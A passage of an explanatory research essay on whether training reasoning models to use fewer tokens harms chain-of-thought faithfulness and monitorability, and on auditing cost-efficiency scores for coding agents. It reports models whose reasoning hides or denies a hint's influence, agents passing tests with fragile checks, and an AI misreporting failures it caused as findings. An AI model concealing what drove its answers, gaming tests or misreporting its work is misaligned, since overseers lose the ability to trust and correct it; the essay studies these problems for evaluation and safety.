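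Training won't necessarily remove such sentences. A twenty-token admission is short compared with the thousands of tokens a reasoning model can spend rechecking its work, so a length penalty may cut the rechecking and leave the admission in place. Length training mostly uses maths problems, where the model has nothing to admit, so any effect on its openness in other tasks is a side effect. Published measurements of this effect disagree.

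### Faithfulness and the hint test

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't read this off the model's internal computation, so they infer it from behaviour. The hint test works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a misleading hint added, such as "A Stanford professor guessed C".
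3. The tester keeps only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. A judge reads the reasoning behind each switched answer and decides whether it admits to using the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint's role. If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and admits the hint's role in 80 of those 200, the rate is 40%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing two models with 200 switched answers each can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points.

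Some tests skip the third step. For arithmetic questions with hints, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports the share of all chains of thought that contain the hinted number, and separately how often the model follows a wrong hint. The second figure is necessary because a model that ignores hints has no hint use to disclose. The first figure can overstate how often the model discloses using a hint. Hints in the paper's training data were right 75% of the time, and a model that ignores a correct hint and does the arithmetic will write the same number.

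### A rise on three small models

The two researchers who found Qwen3-4B skipping parts of spelling and refactoring tasks also gave it the hint test. They used several kinds of hint and 5,000 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. Another language model judged the reasoning and counted it as faithful only if it used the hint to justify the answer.

Faithfulness rose with the penalty weight and the number of training steps. It also rose in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained the same way and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Arora and Zanette. Faithfulness on MMLU increased roughly linearly with how much a model had shortened its reasoning on MATH-500.

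Faithfulness may rise after training because the original model's short answers were already more faithful and training produced more of them. If the original model is faithful in 60% of short answers and 30% of long ones, and training raises the share of short answers from 20% to 80%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 54% with no other change. If the trained model's actual rate is 80%, the remaining 26 points, or 59% of the increase, must have another cause.

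The researchers did this calculation with finer length groups, and for the strongest penalty about 59% of the real increase was left over. They have no convincing explanation for this remainder.

The researchers found a similar result when they then asked each model whether the hint had been a significant input to its decision. They worded the question two ways, with "yes" admitting the influence in one and "no" admitting it in the other, to cancel out any habit of agreeing. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the trained model admitted the influence more often than the original did. This was still true when both models read the original model's reasoning, so training changed more than what the model writes while it reasons.

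### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

According to the two researchers, Arora and Zanette reported the opposite, that faithfulness falls under a length penalty. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The researchers therefore applied both definitions to Arora and Zanette's released models. When they counted mentions, they reproduced the earlier figures within the 95% confidence interval for all but one model. Faithfulness rose with the penalty across the different kinds of hint when they counted reliance instead.

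Both results can be true of the same answers, because a model can mention a hint without openly relying on it. For example, it might write that the professor says C but that it should work the problem out for itself, and then answer C. A keyword search counts this as an admission, although the model implies that the hint did not influence it. The two rates can therefore move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of switched answers, training might lower the share that mention the hint from 50% to 35% while raising the share that openly rely on it from 15% to 25%.

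Reliance is the better definition for finding out what drove an answer, because reasoning that falsely denies an influence is worse evidence than reasoning that omits it. However, measuring reliance depends on how the judge model interprets the reasoning, whereas a keyword search gives the same result every time. Mentions are still useful to a reviewer who only needs a reason to look at the prompt more closely.

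Mention rates also differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions to reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures. They put the hint in the middle for their main tests because it caused the most switching there. Faithfulness rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and changes within one set-up are more informative.

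### Detection under heavy compression

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with Hou and colleagues' hard cap, Aggarwal and Welleck's exact length requests, and the length reward from Kimi k1.5, which scores each response by where its length falls between the shortest and longest in its group. They then measured monitorability, or how well an outside reader, here another language model, can detect a particular influence from the chain of thought alone.

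Their score allows for answers that would have matched the hint without it. Suppose a hint raises the share of answers that match it from 10% to 40%. At least three quarters of the matching answers are then due to the hint. A monitor that flags 60% of all matching answers gets 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for detection. The score multiplies this by a term for avoiding false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero.

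In one test, the prompt revealed the user's own views, and the question was whether the model had adjusted its advice to match them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading sentence, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most trained models scored at most 0.1 lower. But with a request for 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

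Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked at the answers that followed the hint. With the 512-token request, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the hint in 40% of these answers, compared with 6% before training. On Qwen3-4B, the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint only as agreeing with a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count those cases as honest. The stricter definition shows a loss here but showed a gain in the two researchers' study.

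| | The two researchers | Lewis-Lim and colleagues, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an admission | The reasoning uses the hint to justify the answer | A monitor concludes that the hint influenced the answer |
| Judge | GPT-5.1-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Hint | Several kinds, mainly in the middle of the question | Colleagues' opinion or the most frequent diagnosis, added to the question |
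| Training data | About 2,400 maths problems of mixed difficulty | 2,223 competition maths problems |
| Length pressure | Penalty on longer correct answers | Cap, requested length or ranking within the group |
| Compared with | The starting model and success-only training | The starting model |
| Shortest reasoning | About 15% of the original length | About 25% of the original length, measured on other tasks |

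The explicit length request is a more likely reason for the disagreement than the amount of compression, which can't explain it alone because the two researchers compressed their model at least as much. A model told to think for 512 tokens must meet that target whatever the question needs. The other methods let the model determine the length, and they did much less damage.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead point to how much the reasoning shrinks relative to the starting model's, a measure that correlates with the loss at 0.68. These explanations overlap, since asking for shorter reasoning also shrinks it more. Their experiment also lacks a run rewarded only for success, so it can't separate the effect of length pressure from that of reinforcement learning in general.

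Earlier results are mixed too. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that monitorability decreased in toy tasks.

A monitor with a steady detection rate can miss more hint-influenced answers if the model follows hints more often. On Olmo3-7B, the Kimi-style reward raised the effect of the "most frequent diagnosis" hint from 25 to 39 percentage points. If a monitor caught 80% of the affected answers in both cases, it would miss 5 per 100 questions before training and about 8 after it. How often the model switches its answer is therefore worth recording alongside how often it admits using the hint.

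None of these experiments covers agents that work over many turns. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a suitable benchmark, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete its tasks reliably. Cost is also a weaker reason to compress an agent's reasoning. In OpenRouter's price example, all the text the model wrote, including its tool calls, made up about a fifth of the bill, so halving the reasoning would directly save at most a tenth. It could save more by shortening the history that the agent resends on later turns.

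### Predicting the model's next answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness without hints. If a chain of thought describes how a model decides, reading it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. They gave three other language models a question and the tested model's answer, and had them guess its answer to a related question, first without and then with its chain of thought. If a is the share of correct guesses, the score is

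(a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

Before training, Olmo3-7B's reasoning raised the observers' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible gain. After training with length requests, its reasoning raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.8% when 3,000 tokens were requested, or 20% of the possible gain. Across all models and methods, this share fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. But the hard cap shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without lowering the share, and the Kimi-style reward shortened it by 65% while raising the share from 29.8% to 33.1%.

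In eight of the 11 settings where the score fell, more than half of the loss came from the model answering the same question differently from one attempt to the next. No explanation can make such a model fully predictable. Changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and at only 0.46 with changes in length.

In the clearest case, the model predicts from a patient's record whether the patient has diabetes. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After training, with 1,000 tokens requested, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half of samples for prediabetic patients, and a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

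Shorter reasoning doesn't always make answers less consistent. Qwen3-4B became more consistent at predicting the outcome of bank marketing calls after training with length requests. Nohara and colleagues had also found that a model's individual answers to maths problems differed more from its most common answer when its reasoning was longer. A designer can check consistency with little compute by running the same input ten times and recording how often the most common answer appears.

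### Restoring evidence after compression

If a model has already lost some of this evidence, further training may bring part of it back. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than those above. They first shortened its reasoning by training it on GPQA, graduate-level science questions, with a length penalty that applied only when every response in a group was correct. After 200 steps, median reasoning length on the GPQA-Diamond test questions had fallen from 881 tokens to 261, and accuracy from 50.4% to 44.3%.

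The monitorability score comes from a judge model rather than a hint test. The judge rates each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person can follow it). The score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. Compression lowered the average on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48.

The further training rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. The trainer compares an output's probability after the reasoning that led to it with its average probability after the reasoning from every attempt at the same question. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, divided by the output's length in tokens. If both are 0.8, the reward is zero. A separate constraint limits how much the model's outputs for a given piece of reasoning can change.

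On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token saving. The table also gives the equivalent figures for a model that stopped compressing after 100 steps, calculated from Anwar and colleagues' results for that checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Further training: lost score recovered | Further training: token saving kept | Stopping at step 100: loss avoided | Stopping at step 100: token saving kept |
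|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 80% | 44% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 82% | 44% | 85% |
| AIME | 24% | 73% | 44% | 76% |

Stopping early would have done about as well on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and better on AIME, with no second stage of training. But AIME accuracy was 64.2% after further training, compared with 60.8% at step 100, and the least monitorable responses on GPQA-Diamond improved more. Further training also worked well from the step-100 checkpoint. With a tighter constraint, that model scored 3.72 on GPQA-Diamond using 486 tokens, close to the original 3.79 at little more than half the length.

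Reasoning can score high on coverage and legibility without including what drove the answer. In one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' examples, a question about a patient with a high fever and rigid muscles after surgery comes with a hint that points to the wrong drug. Qwen3-8B chose that drug before and after training. The original model's reasoning cited the hint as the reason, while the compressed model's reasoning gave a clinical argument. That argument could score well on coverage and legibility but would fail the hint test.

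## Judging whether a better performance-to-cost ratio means better solutions

A performance-to-cost ratio divides the share of tasks a trained model solves by some function of the tokens it uses per task. The ratio makes models easy to rank, but it can rise because a model solves more tasks, uses fewer tokens on the same tasks, or gives up sooner on hard ones.

### What a single score hides

Li and colleagues rank coding agents, including those they trained with HERO, by a Token-efficient Resolution Score:

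TRS = R / √(1 + C)

R is the percentage of tasks solved, and C is the average number of tokens per task, in millions. The table gives the published scores for six agents on SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns are calculated from the same data.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) | TRS | TRS with tokens in tens of millions | Tokens per solved task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
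| Gemma-4-26B | 35.4% | 2.3 | 19.5 | 31.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0% | 4.5 | 19.2 | 37.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.8% | 4.5 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain GRPO | 37.4% | 6.8 | 13.4 | 28.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 | 17.1 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HERO without gate or clipping | 29.2% | 2.1 | 16.6 | 26.5 | 7.2 |

Gemma has a slightly higher TRS than Qwen3.5-9B, although it solves almost ten fewer tasks per hundred. Plain GRPO raised the 4B model's success rate from 32.8% to 37.4%, yet its TRS fell. At 6.8 million tokens, GRPO would have needed a success rate of 39.1% to keep TRS unchanged. HERO without its two safeguards solves fewer tasks than the untrained model, but its TRS is 2.6 points higher.

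These rankings follow from an exchange rate between success and tokens that no user chose. If an agent that uses 4.5 million tokens and solves 32.8% of tasks uses another million, it has to solve 2.9 percentage points more to keep its TRS unchanged. An agent that solves 60% with the same number of tokens has to gain 5.2 points. It is hard to see why one more solved task should justify fewer tokens just because the agent already solves many others.

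The 1 under the square root also makes the ranking depend on the unit used for C. If C is measured in tens of millions of tokens, Qwen3.5-9B moves well ahead of Gemma and GRPO's loss becomes a gain. On maths problems, where a response takes a few thousand tokens, C is so close to zero that TRS nearly equals accuracy.

### When cost per solved task is the right measure

There is a good argument for one ratio. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the user reruns the agent until it succeeds. This takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per solved task is

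c / p

An agent that uses 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time needs an average of 8 million tokens per solved task. This calculation holds if attempts are independent, the user detects every failure at no cost, and the user can retry as often as needed. A program that writes mathematical proofs for an automatic proof checker comes close to meeting these conditions. When they hold, even the guesser from the earlier comparison of policies is more efficient than policy B, since it needs 2,000 tokens per solved task and policy B needs 25,000.

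Retries help less than the formula suggests when some tasks are much harder than others. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right in 60.8% of its attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2025, but failed all eight attempts on five of them. If it had had the same chance on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved each one at least once in eight attempts.

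Using the average success rate can greatly understate the cost. If half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% rate, the average is 50% and the formula gives 2c. The true average cost is about 5.6c, because each hard task takes ten attempts on average. A designer can avoid this error by calculating the cost for each task separately and limiting the number of retries.

Free detection is also rare in software work. A benchmark comes with tests for every task, but a newly reported bug usually has no test that proves a fix is right. Suppose tokens cost $0.50 per million, close to the average in OpenRouter's example. Gemma then costs $3.25 per solved task and Qwen3.5-9B $5.00. If someone has to check each attempt, Qwen3.5-9B becomes cheaper once a check costs more than $2.91, about three minutes of work at $60 an hour.

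Automatic checking is getting cheaper and more accurate. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors language models find in policy research papers. In the eighteen months to February 2026, the share of errors that the best models missed fell from more than two thirds to one in six. In July, one model found 99% of the errors in a test where each paper had one error. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. These results don't carry over directly to code, and a checker that finds every error may also reject good work, causing unnecessary retries.

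A model that training has damaged can also score well on tokens per correct answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B used about 6,250 tokens per correct answer before training. Training with a bonus for short correct answers reduced this to about 2,670 in the stable run and about 990 in the collapsed run, where accuracy had fallen from 88.8% to 59.6%.

The choice of cost measure also matters. Pruning and summarising the untrained 4B coding agent's history raised its TRS from 14.0 to 15.3. But the agent solved fewer tasks, and each solved task cost about 36% more money because the edits disrupted caching.

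### The price of an undetected failure

Suppose a share u of failed attempts passes the user's check, and each one that gets through causes damage D. The average cost per solved task is then

(c + (1 − p) × u × D) / p

An agent with a low success rate produces more failures for every success, so it has more chances to do damage. With u at 10% and tokens at $0.50 per million, the costs per solved task are:

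| Agent | No damage | $10 per undetected failure | $100 per undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | $3.25 | $5.07 | $21.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $5.00 | $6.22 | $17.22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | $6.86 | $8.91 | $27.35 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain GRPO | $9.09 | $10.76 | $25.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HERO | $5.63 | $7.13 | $20.63 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HERO without gate or clipping | $3.60 | $6.02 | $27.84 |

Qwen3.5-9B becomes cheaper than Gemma once an undetected failure costs more than about $29. GRPO's extra tokens save more than they cost once such a failure costs more than about $59. HERO without its safeguards goes from second cheapest to most expensive.

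A bad patch can easily do more than $100 of damage. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models write patches for six serious security vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few patches met that standard. Some protected only part of the vulnerable code, and some added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

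The table uses the same u for every agent, which favours agents trained with a token penalty. If such training encourages agents to pass the tests in ways that use few tokens but don't solve the task, u rises while the measured success rate also goes up. Detecting this requires a stricter check than the one used in training.

### Success plotted against cost

A designer can plot success against cost instead of choosing an exchange rate between them. The accuracy-cost frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both. Li and colleagues tested untrained models on SWE-bench Verified, and the frontier for those models contains Gemma (35.4% at 2.3 million tokens), KAT-Dev-32B (48.4% at 2.4 million) and Qwen3.5-35B (57.2% at 2.9 million).

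Qwen3.5-9B isn't on this frontier, because KAT-Dev-32B solves more tasks with about half as many tokens. Gemma is on the frontier only because it uses 0.1 million fewer tokens than KAT-Dev-32B. Running KAT-Dev-32B on 23 of every 24 tasks and skipping the last would use as many tokens as Gemma and solve about 46% of all the tasks. So Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B, which TRS was supposed to rank against each other, are both poor choices.

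The plot also shows that comparing HERO with plain GRPO doesn't require a ratio. HERO solves more tasks with fewer tokens at all three model sizes, so it wins however success is weighed against tokens. A ratio affects the decision only when one system solves more tasks and the other uses fewer tokens, which is also when the choice of formula matters most.

Models of different sizes differ in price per token, so a plot comparing them should show cost in money rather than tokens. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from the company that makes the agent Devin, plots each model's score against its average cost per attempt at list prices. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was at the expensive end of the frontier, and smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI were at the cheap end.

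The cost of each extra success can help a user choose between two systems on the frontier. Qwen3.5-35B uses 0.5 million more tokens per task than KAT-Dev-32B and solves 8.8 more tasks per hundred, which works out to 5.7 million tokens for each additional solved task. If the two models cost the same per token, that is about $2.84, and a user who values a solved task at more than that should choose Qwen3.5-35B.

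### Accuracy at the same budget

When training makes a model both shorter and less accurate, a single point for each model doesn't show whether the starting model would have lost as much at the lower cost. Testing both under the same limits does. For the 4B coding agent, a limit on turns provides such a comparison:

| Benchmark and setting | Untrained | HERO |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, no extra turn limit | 32.8% at 4.5 million | 40.0% at 4.5 million |
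| Verified, with turn limit | 29.0% at 3.0 million | 36.0% at 3.1 million |
| Multilingual, with turn limit | 16.7% at 3.1 million | 21.0% at 3.1 million |

HERO's advantage of four to seven points over the untrained model at nearly equal token use is better evidence of improvement than its higher TRS. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token penalty, because the untrained model has had no reinforcement learning. To isolate that effect, Li and colleagues would have to run the GRPO-trained model under the same turn limit.

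Testing at one token limit isn't enough, because the ranking of rewards can change with the limit. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under several rewards and tested it with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The reward from Kimi k1.5 did best at 2,000 tokens, but at 32,000 the accuracy of the model trained with it stagnated or collapsed on several benchmarks. Under another reward, LASER, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell early in training and then recovered. Testing only at 2,000 tokens would have favored the Kimi reward and missed the damage to the model's performance on problems that need more tokens.

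A token limit that is too low can also make a capable model look incapable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An evaluator should report the share of attempts that hit the limit alongside accuracy.

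### Splitting results by difficulty and outcome

Average accuracy on a benchmark can hide a loss on hard tasks. Suppose 80% of the tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and training raises accuracy on the easy tasks from 95% to 96% but lowers it on the hard ones from 40% to 32%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, from 84.0% to 83.2%, even though the model solves a fifth fewer hard tasks.

The difficulty groups have to come from separate data. If the "hard" tasks are those the original model failed in the same test, they will include some it failed through bad luck. The trained model will solve some of these by chance and appear to have improved. An evaluator can instead sort the tasks using human ratings or earlier attempts by the original model, and then run both models again.

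Results can also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, by field. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Token counts also need to be reported separately for correct and wrong attempts, because the two usually differ in length. Suppose correct answers average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 12,000. If accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, the average length falls from 8,000 to 6,000 tokens, even though neither kind of answer has become shorter. A designer who looked only at the average would attribute the reduction to the length penalty, when it came from solving more problems.

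Wu and colleagues recommend tracking length separately for correct and incorrect responses. In one experiment, they trained a model with a 4,000-token target but ignored every response above it, so long responses were neither rewarded nor penalised. After about 200 steps, the model began to produce many overlong responses, nearly all of them wrong, but it didn't collapse. Someone tracking only the average length would have thought the model had gone back to long reasoning in general.

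Another version ignored all wrong answers and penalised correct ones longer than the target. All the positive examples were then short and all the negative ones long, so nothing in training showed that a short answer could be wrong. After 400 steps, answer length collapsed and the model stopped reasoning.

HERO used fewer tokens than GRPO in both its successful and its failed attempts, so the saving didn't come only from giving up earlier on tasks it would have failed anyway.

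### How many tasks it takes to see a small loss

Developers often report that a shorter model lost "only" a point or two, or lost nothing. Most benchmarks are too small to tell these apart. When two models attempt the same tasks once each, only tasks that one model solves and the other fails tell them apart. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the true difference in success rates, the number of tasks needed is about

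7.84 × d / δ²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. The last column below is for models that attempt separate sets of tasks and solve about half of them.

| True loss | Same tasks, models differ on 10% | Same tasks, models differ on 20% | Separate tasks, number per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 9,800 |
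| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,680 | 39,200 |

If two agents differ on 20% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, comparing a single run of each can reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more. Li and colleagues averaged three runs of each experiment, which would lower this threshold to about 3.2 points if all the disagreement were random variation between attempts, and by less otherwise. HERO's lead over GRPO with the largest model was 1.4 points, which is below even the lower threshold.

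AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Evaluators make scores look finer-grained by sampling each problem several times. Wu and colleagues sampled each problem eight times, giving 240 attempts per model both before and after training with a length cap. The table converts their percentages back into counts.

| Model | Correct attempts of 240, before | After | Problems solved at least once, before | After | Tokens before | Tokens after |
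|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 59 | 8 | 11 | 14,900 | 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84 | 93 | 18 | 18 | 17,700 | 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 109 | 112 | 20 | 21 | 9,100 | 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 182 | 183 | 27 | 26 | 20,900 | 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 158 | 161 | 26 | 25 | 17,900 | 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 146 | 146 | 25 | 23 | 6,900 | 5,100 |

The smallest model clearly improved. For the last four, accuracy changed by between zero and three attempts, which is compatible with a small gain or a small loss. The number of problems solved at least once fell for the last three models. Training may have narrowed the range of approaches they try, but differences of one or two problems are weak evidence. The checkpoints also ranged from step 100 to step 1,440 of training. If Wu and colleagues chose them by their AIME scores, the results would be somewhat too favourable.

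More attempts per problem can't make up for having so few problems. Suppose training changes the success rate by a different amount on each problem, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even with unlimited attempts, 30 problems would leave a standard error of 1.8 points in the estimated average change for problems of this kind. Reliably detecting a one-point loss would take about 780 problems.

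Running models as agents adds further noise to their scores. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with ten random seeds on a tool-use benchmark. Scores on multi-turn tasks varied by up to about 3%, because a small early difference can change the rest of an attempt. Changing how the software formatted the conversation history moved scores by 6% to 8%. For Qwen3-4B, adding a few instructions to the prompt helped about as much as reinforcement learning typically does. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the models use the same prompt, history format and tools.

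Variation between training runs can be even larger. Lee and colleagues' two runs with the same reward ended almost 25 points apart, a gap that nobody could detect by testing only one run, however many problems they used. To show that a reward is safe, a designer needs several training runs as well as enough test problems.

"No significant loss" is a weak result when the test is small. If two agents get different results on 10% of 500 tasks and the trained agent scores one percentage point lower, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to accept the trained agent only if the interval excludes any larger loss.

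### Whether passing the tests means success

More tasks don't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can be too narrow, accepting only one way of writing a fix, or too wide, requiring behaviour that the task never mentioned. The paper also reports that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks during training.

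Such leakage inflates a performance-to-cost ratio in two ways. An agent that remembers a fix is more likely to pass the tests, and it uses fewer tokens because it can skip most of the searching. Training with a token penalty might therefore favour remembering a fix over reading the code. This is speculation, but a designer can test it by checking whether the largest token savings come from older public tasks.

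OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but less than five months later the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. If no solution can pass a broken task, a real difference of two points appears as 1.4 points. The problem isn't limited to these two benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks newly reviewed by Epoch AI, one passed, three were flawed and four didn't provide enough information to judge.

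Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leakage checks and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for comparing token-penalised models, because it would show whether they keep their advantage once the faulty tasks are removed.

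Even a correct test suite may accept code that a project's maintainers wouldn't want. FrontierCode 2.0 grades solutions on whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted total.

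Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and a thorough agent should fix both. With the date bug, the agent would check whether other functions also fail on 29 February. A token penalty would discourage that search, and an evaluation like this one could show that the agent had become less thorough.

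Cognition's results show that a model's rank can depend heavily on the benchmark. SWE-2 came third of eight on FrontierCode 1.1 with 50.0%, but sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first, and its score fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. Version 2.0's stricter criteria can't explain all of these changes, because the tasks changed too. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

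Epoch AI's staff test models on more than code, grading work such as graphic design and research planning against the standard they expect of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index. In an earlier round of 11 tasks, which Hong and colleagues reported in October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

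A score of 65% here means the work met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong and colleagues point out that such work still fails the task, because they would reject it or send it back if a person had submitted it. Dividing the 65% by tokens would give a respectable ratio even if the model hadn't finished any task to the required standard. When partial work has little value, the ratio should use the share of tasks for which someone would accept the work.

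### An audit in five steps

A designer can use the following steps to check whether a token penalty has produced better solutions. The first comes before training, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure makes the new model look best.

1. **Fix the cost measure.** Write down which tokens count, the price of each type, the cost of checking an attempt and a rough cost for an undetected failure. Set the largest acceptable loss in success at the same time.
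2. **Hold out a stronger verifier.** Keep a set of tests, and if possible a maintainer's review, that never affects the reward or the choice of checkpoint. Apply it to attempts that passed the ordinary tests. If the ordinary tests reject 100 attempts and the stronger check finds eight more failures among those that passed, 8 of 108 failures went undetected, so u is about 7%.
3. **Compare at matched cost.** Test the new model, the starting model and a model trained only on success at several budgets, including one well above the new model's usual length. Use the same prompts and tools for all three, and split the results by difficulty and outcome.
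4. **Read the shortest successes.** The penalty reinforces these most strongly, so shortcuts should be most common among them. If a reviewer reads 60 attempts chosen at random from the shortest tenth and finds no false success, the true share in that tenth is probably below 5%. Reading some successes of ordinary length as well shows whether any problem is specific to the short ones.
5. **Test unfamiliar tasks.** Use projects published after the model's training data ends, a different agent program, and tasks that are longer than those in training or from another field. Wu and colleagues trained only on maths, but the effects on length and accuracy were similar on programming problems. A model can therefore start saving tokens on work where nobody has checked whether the shorter attempts are good enough.
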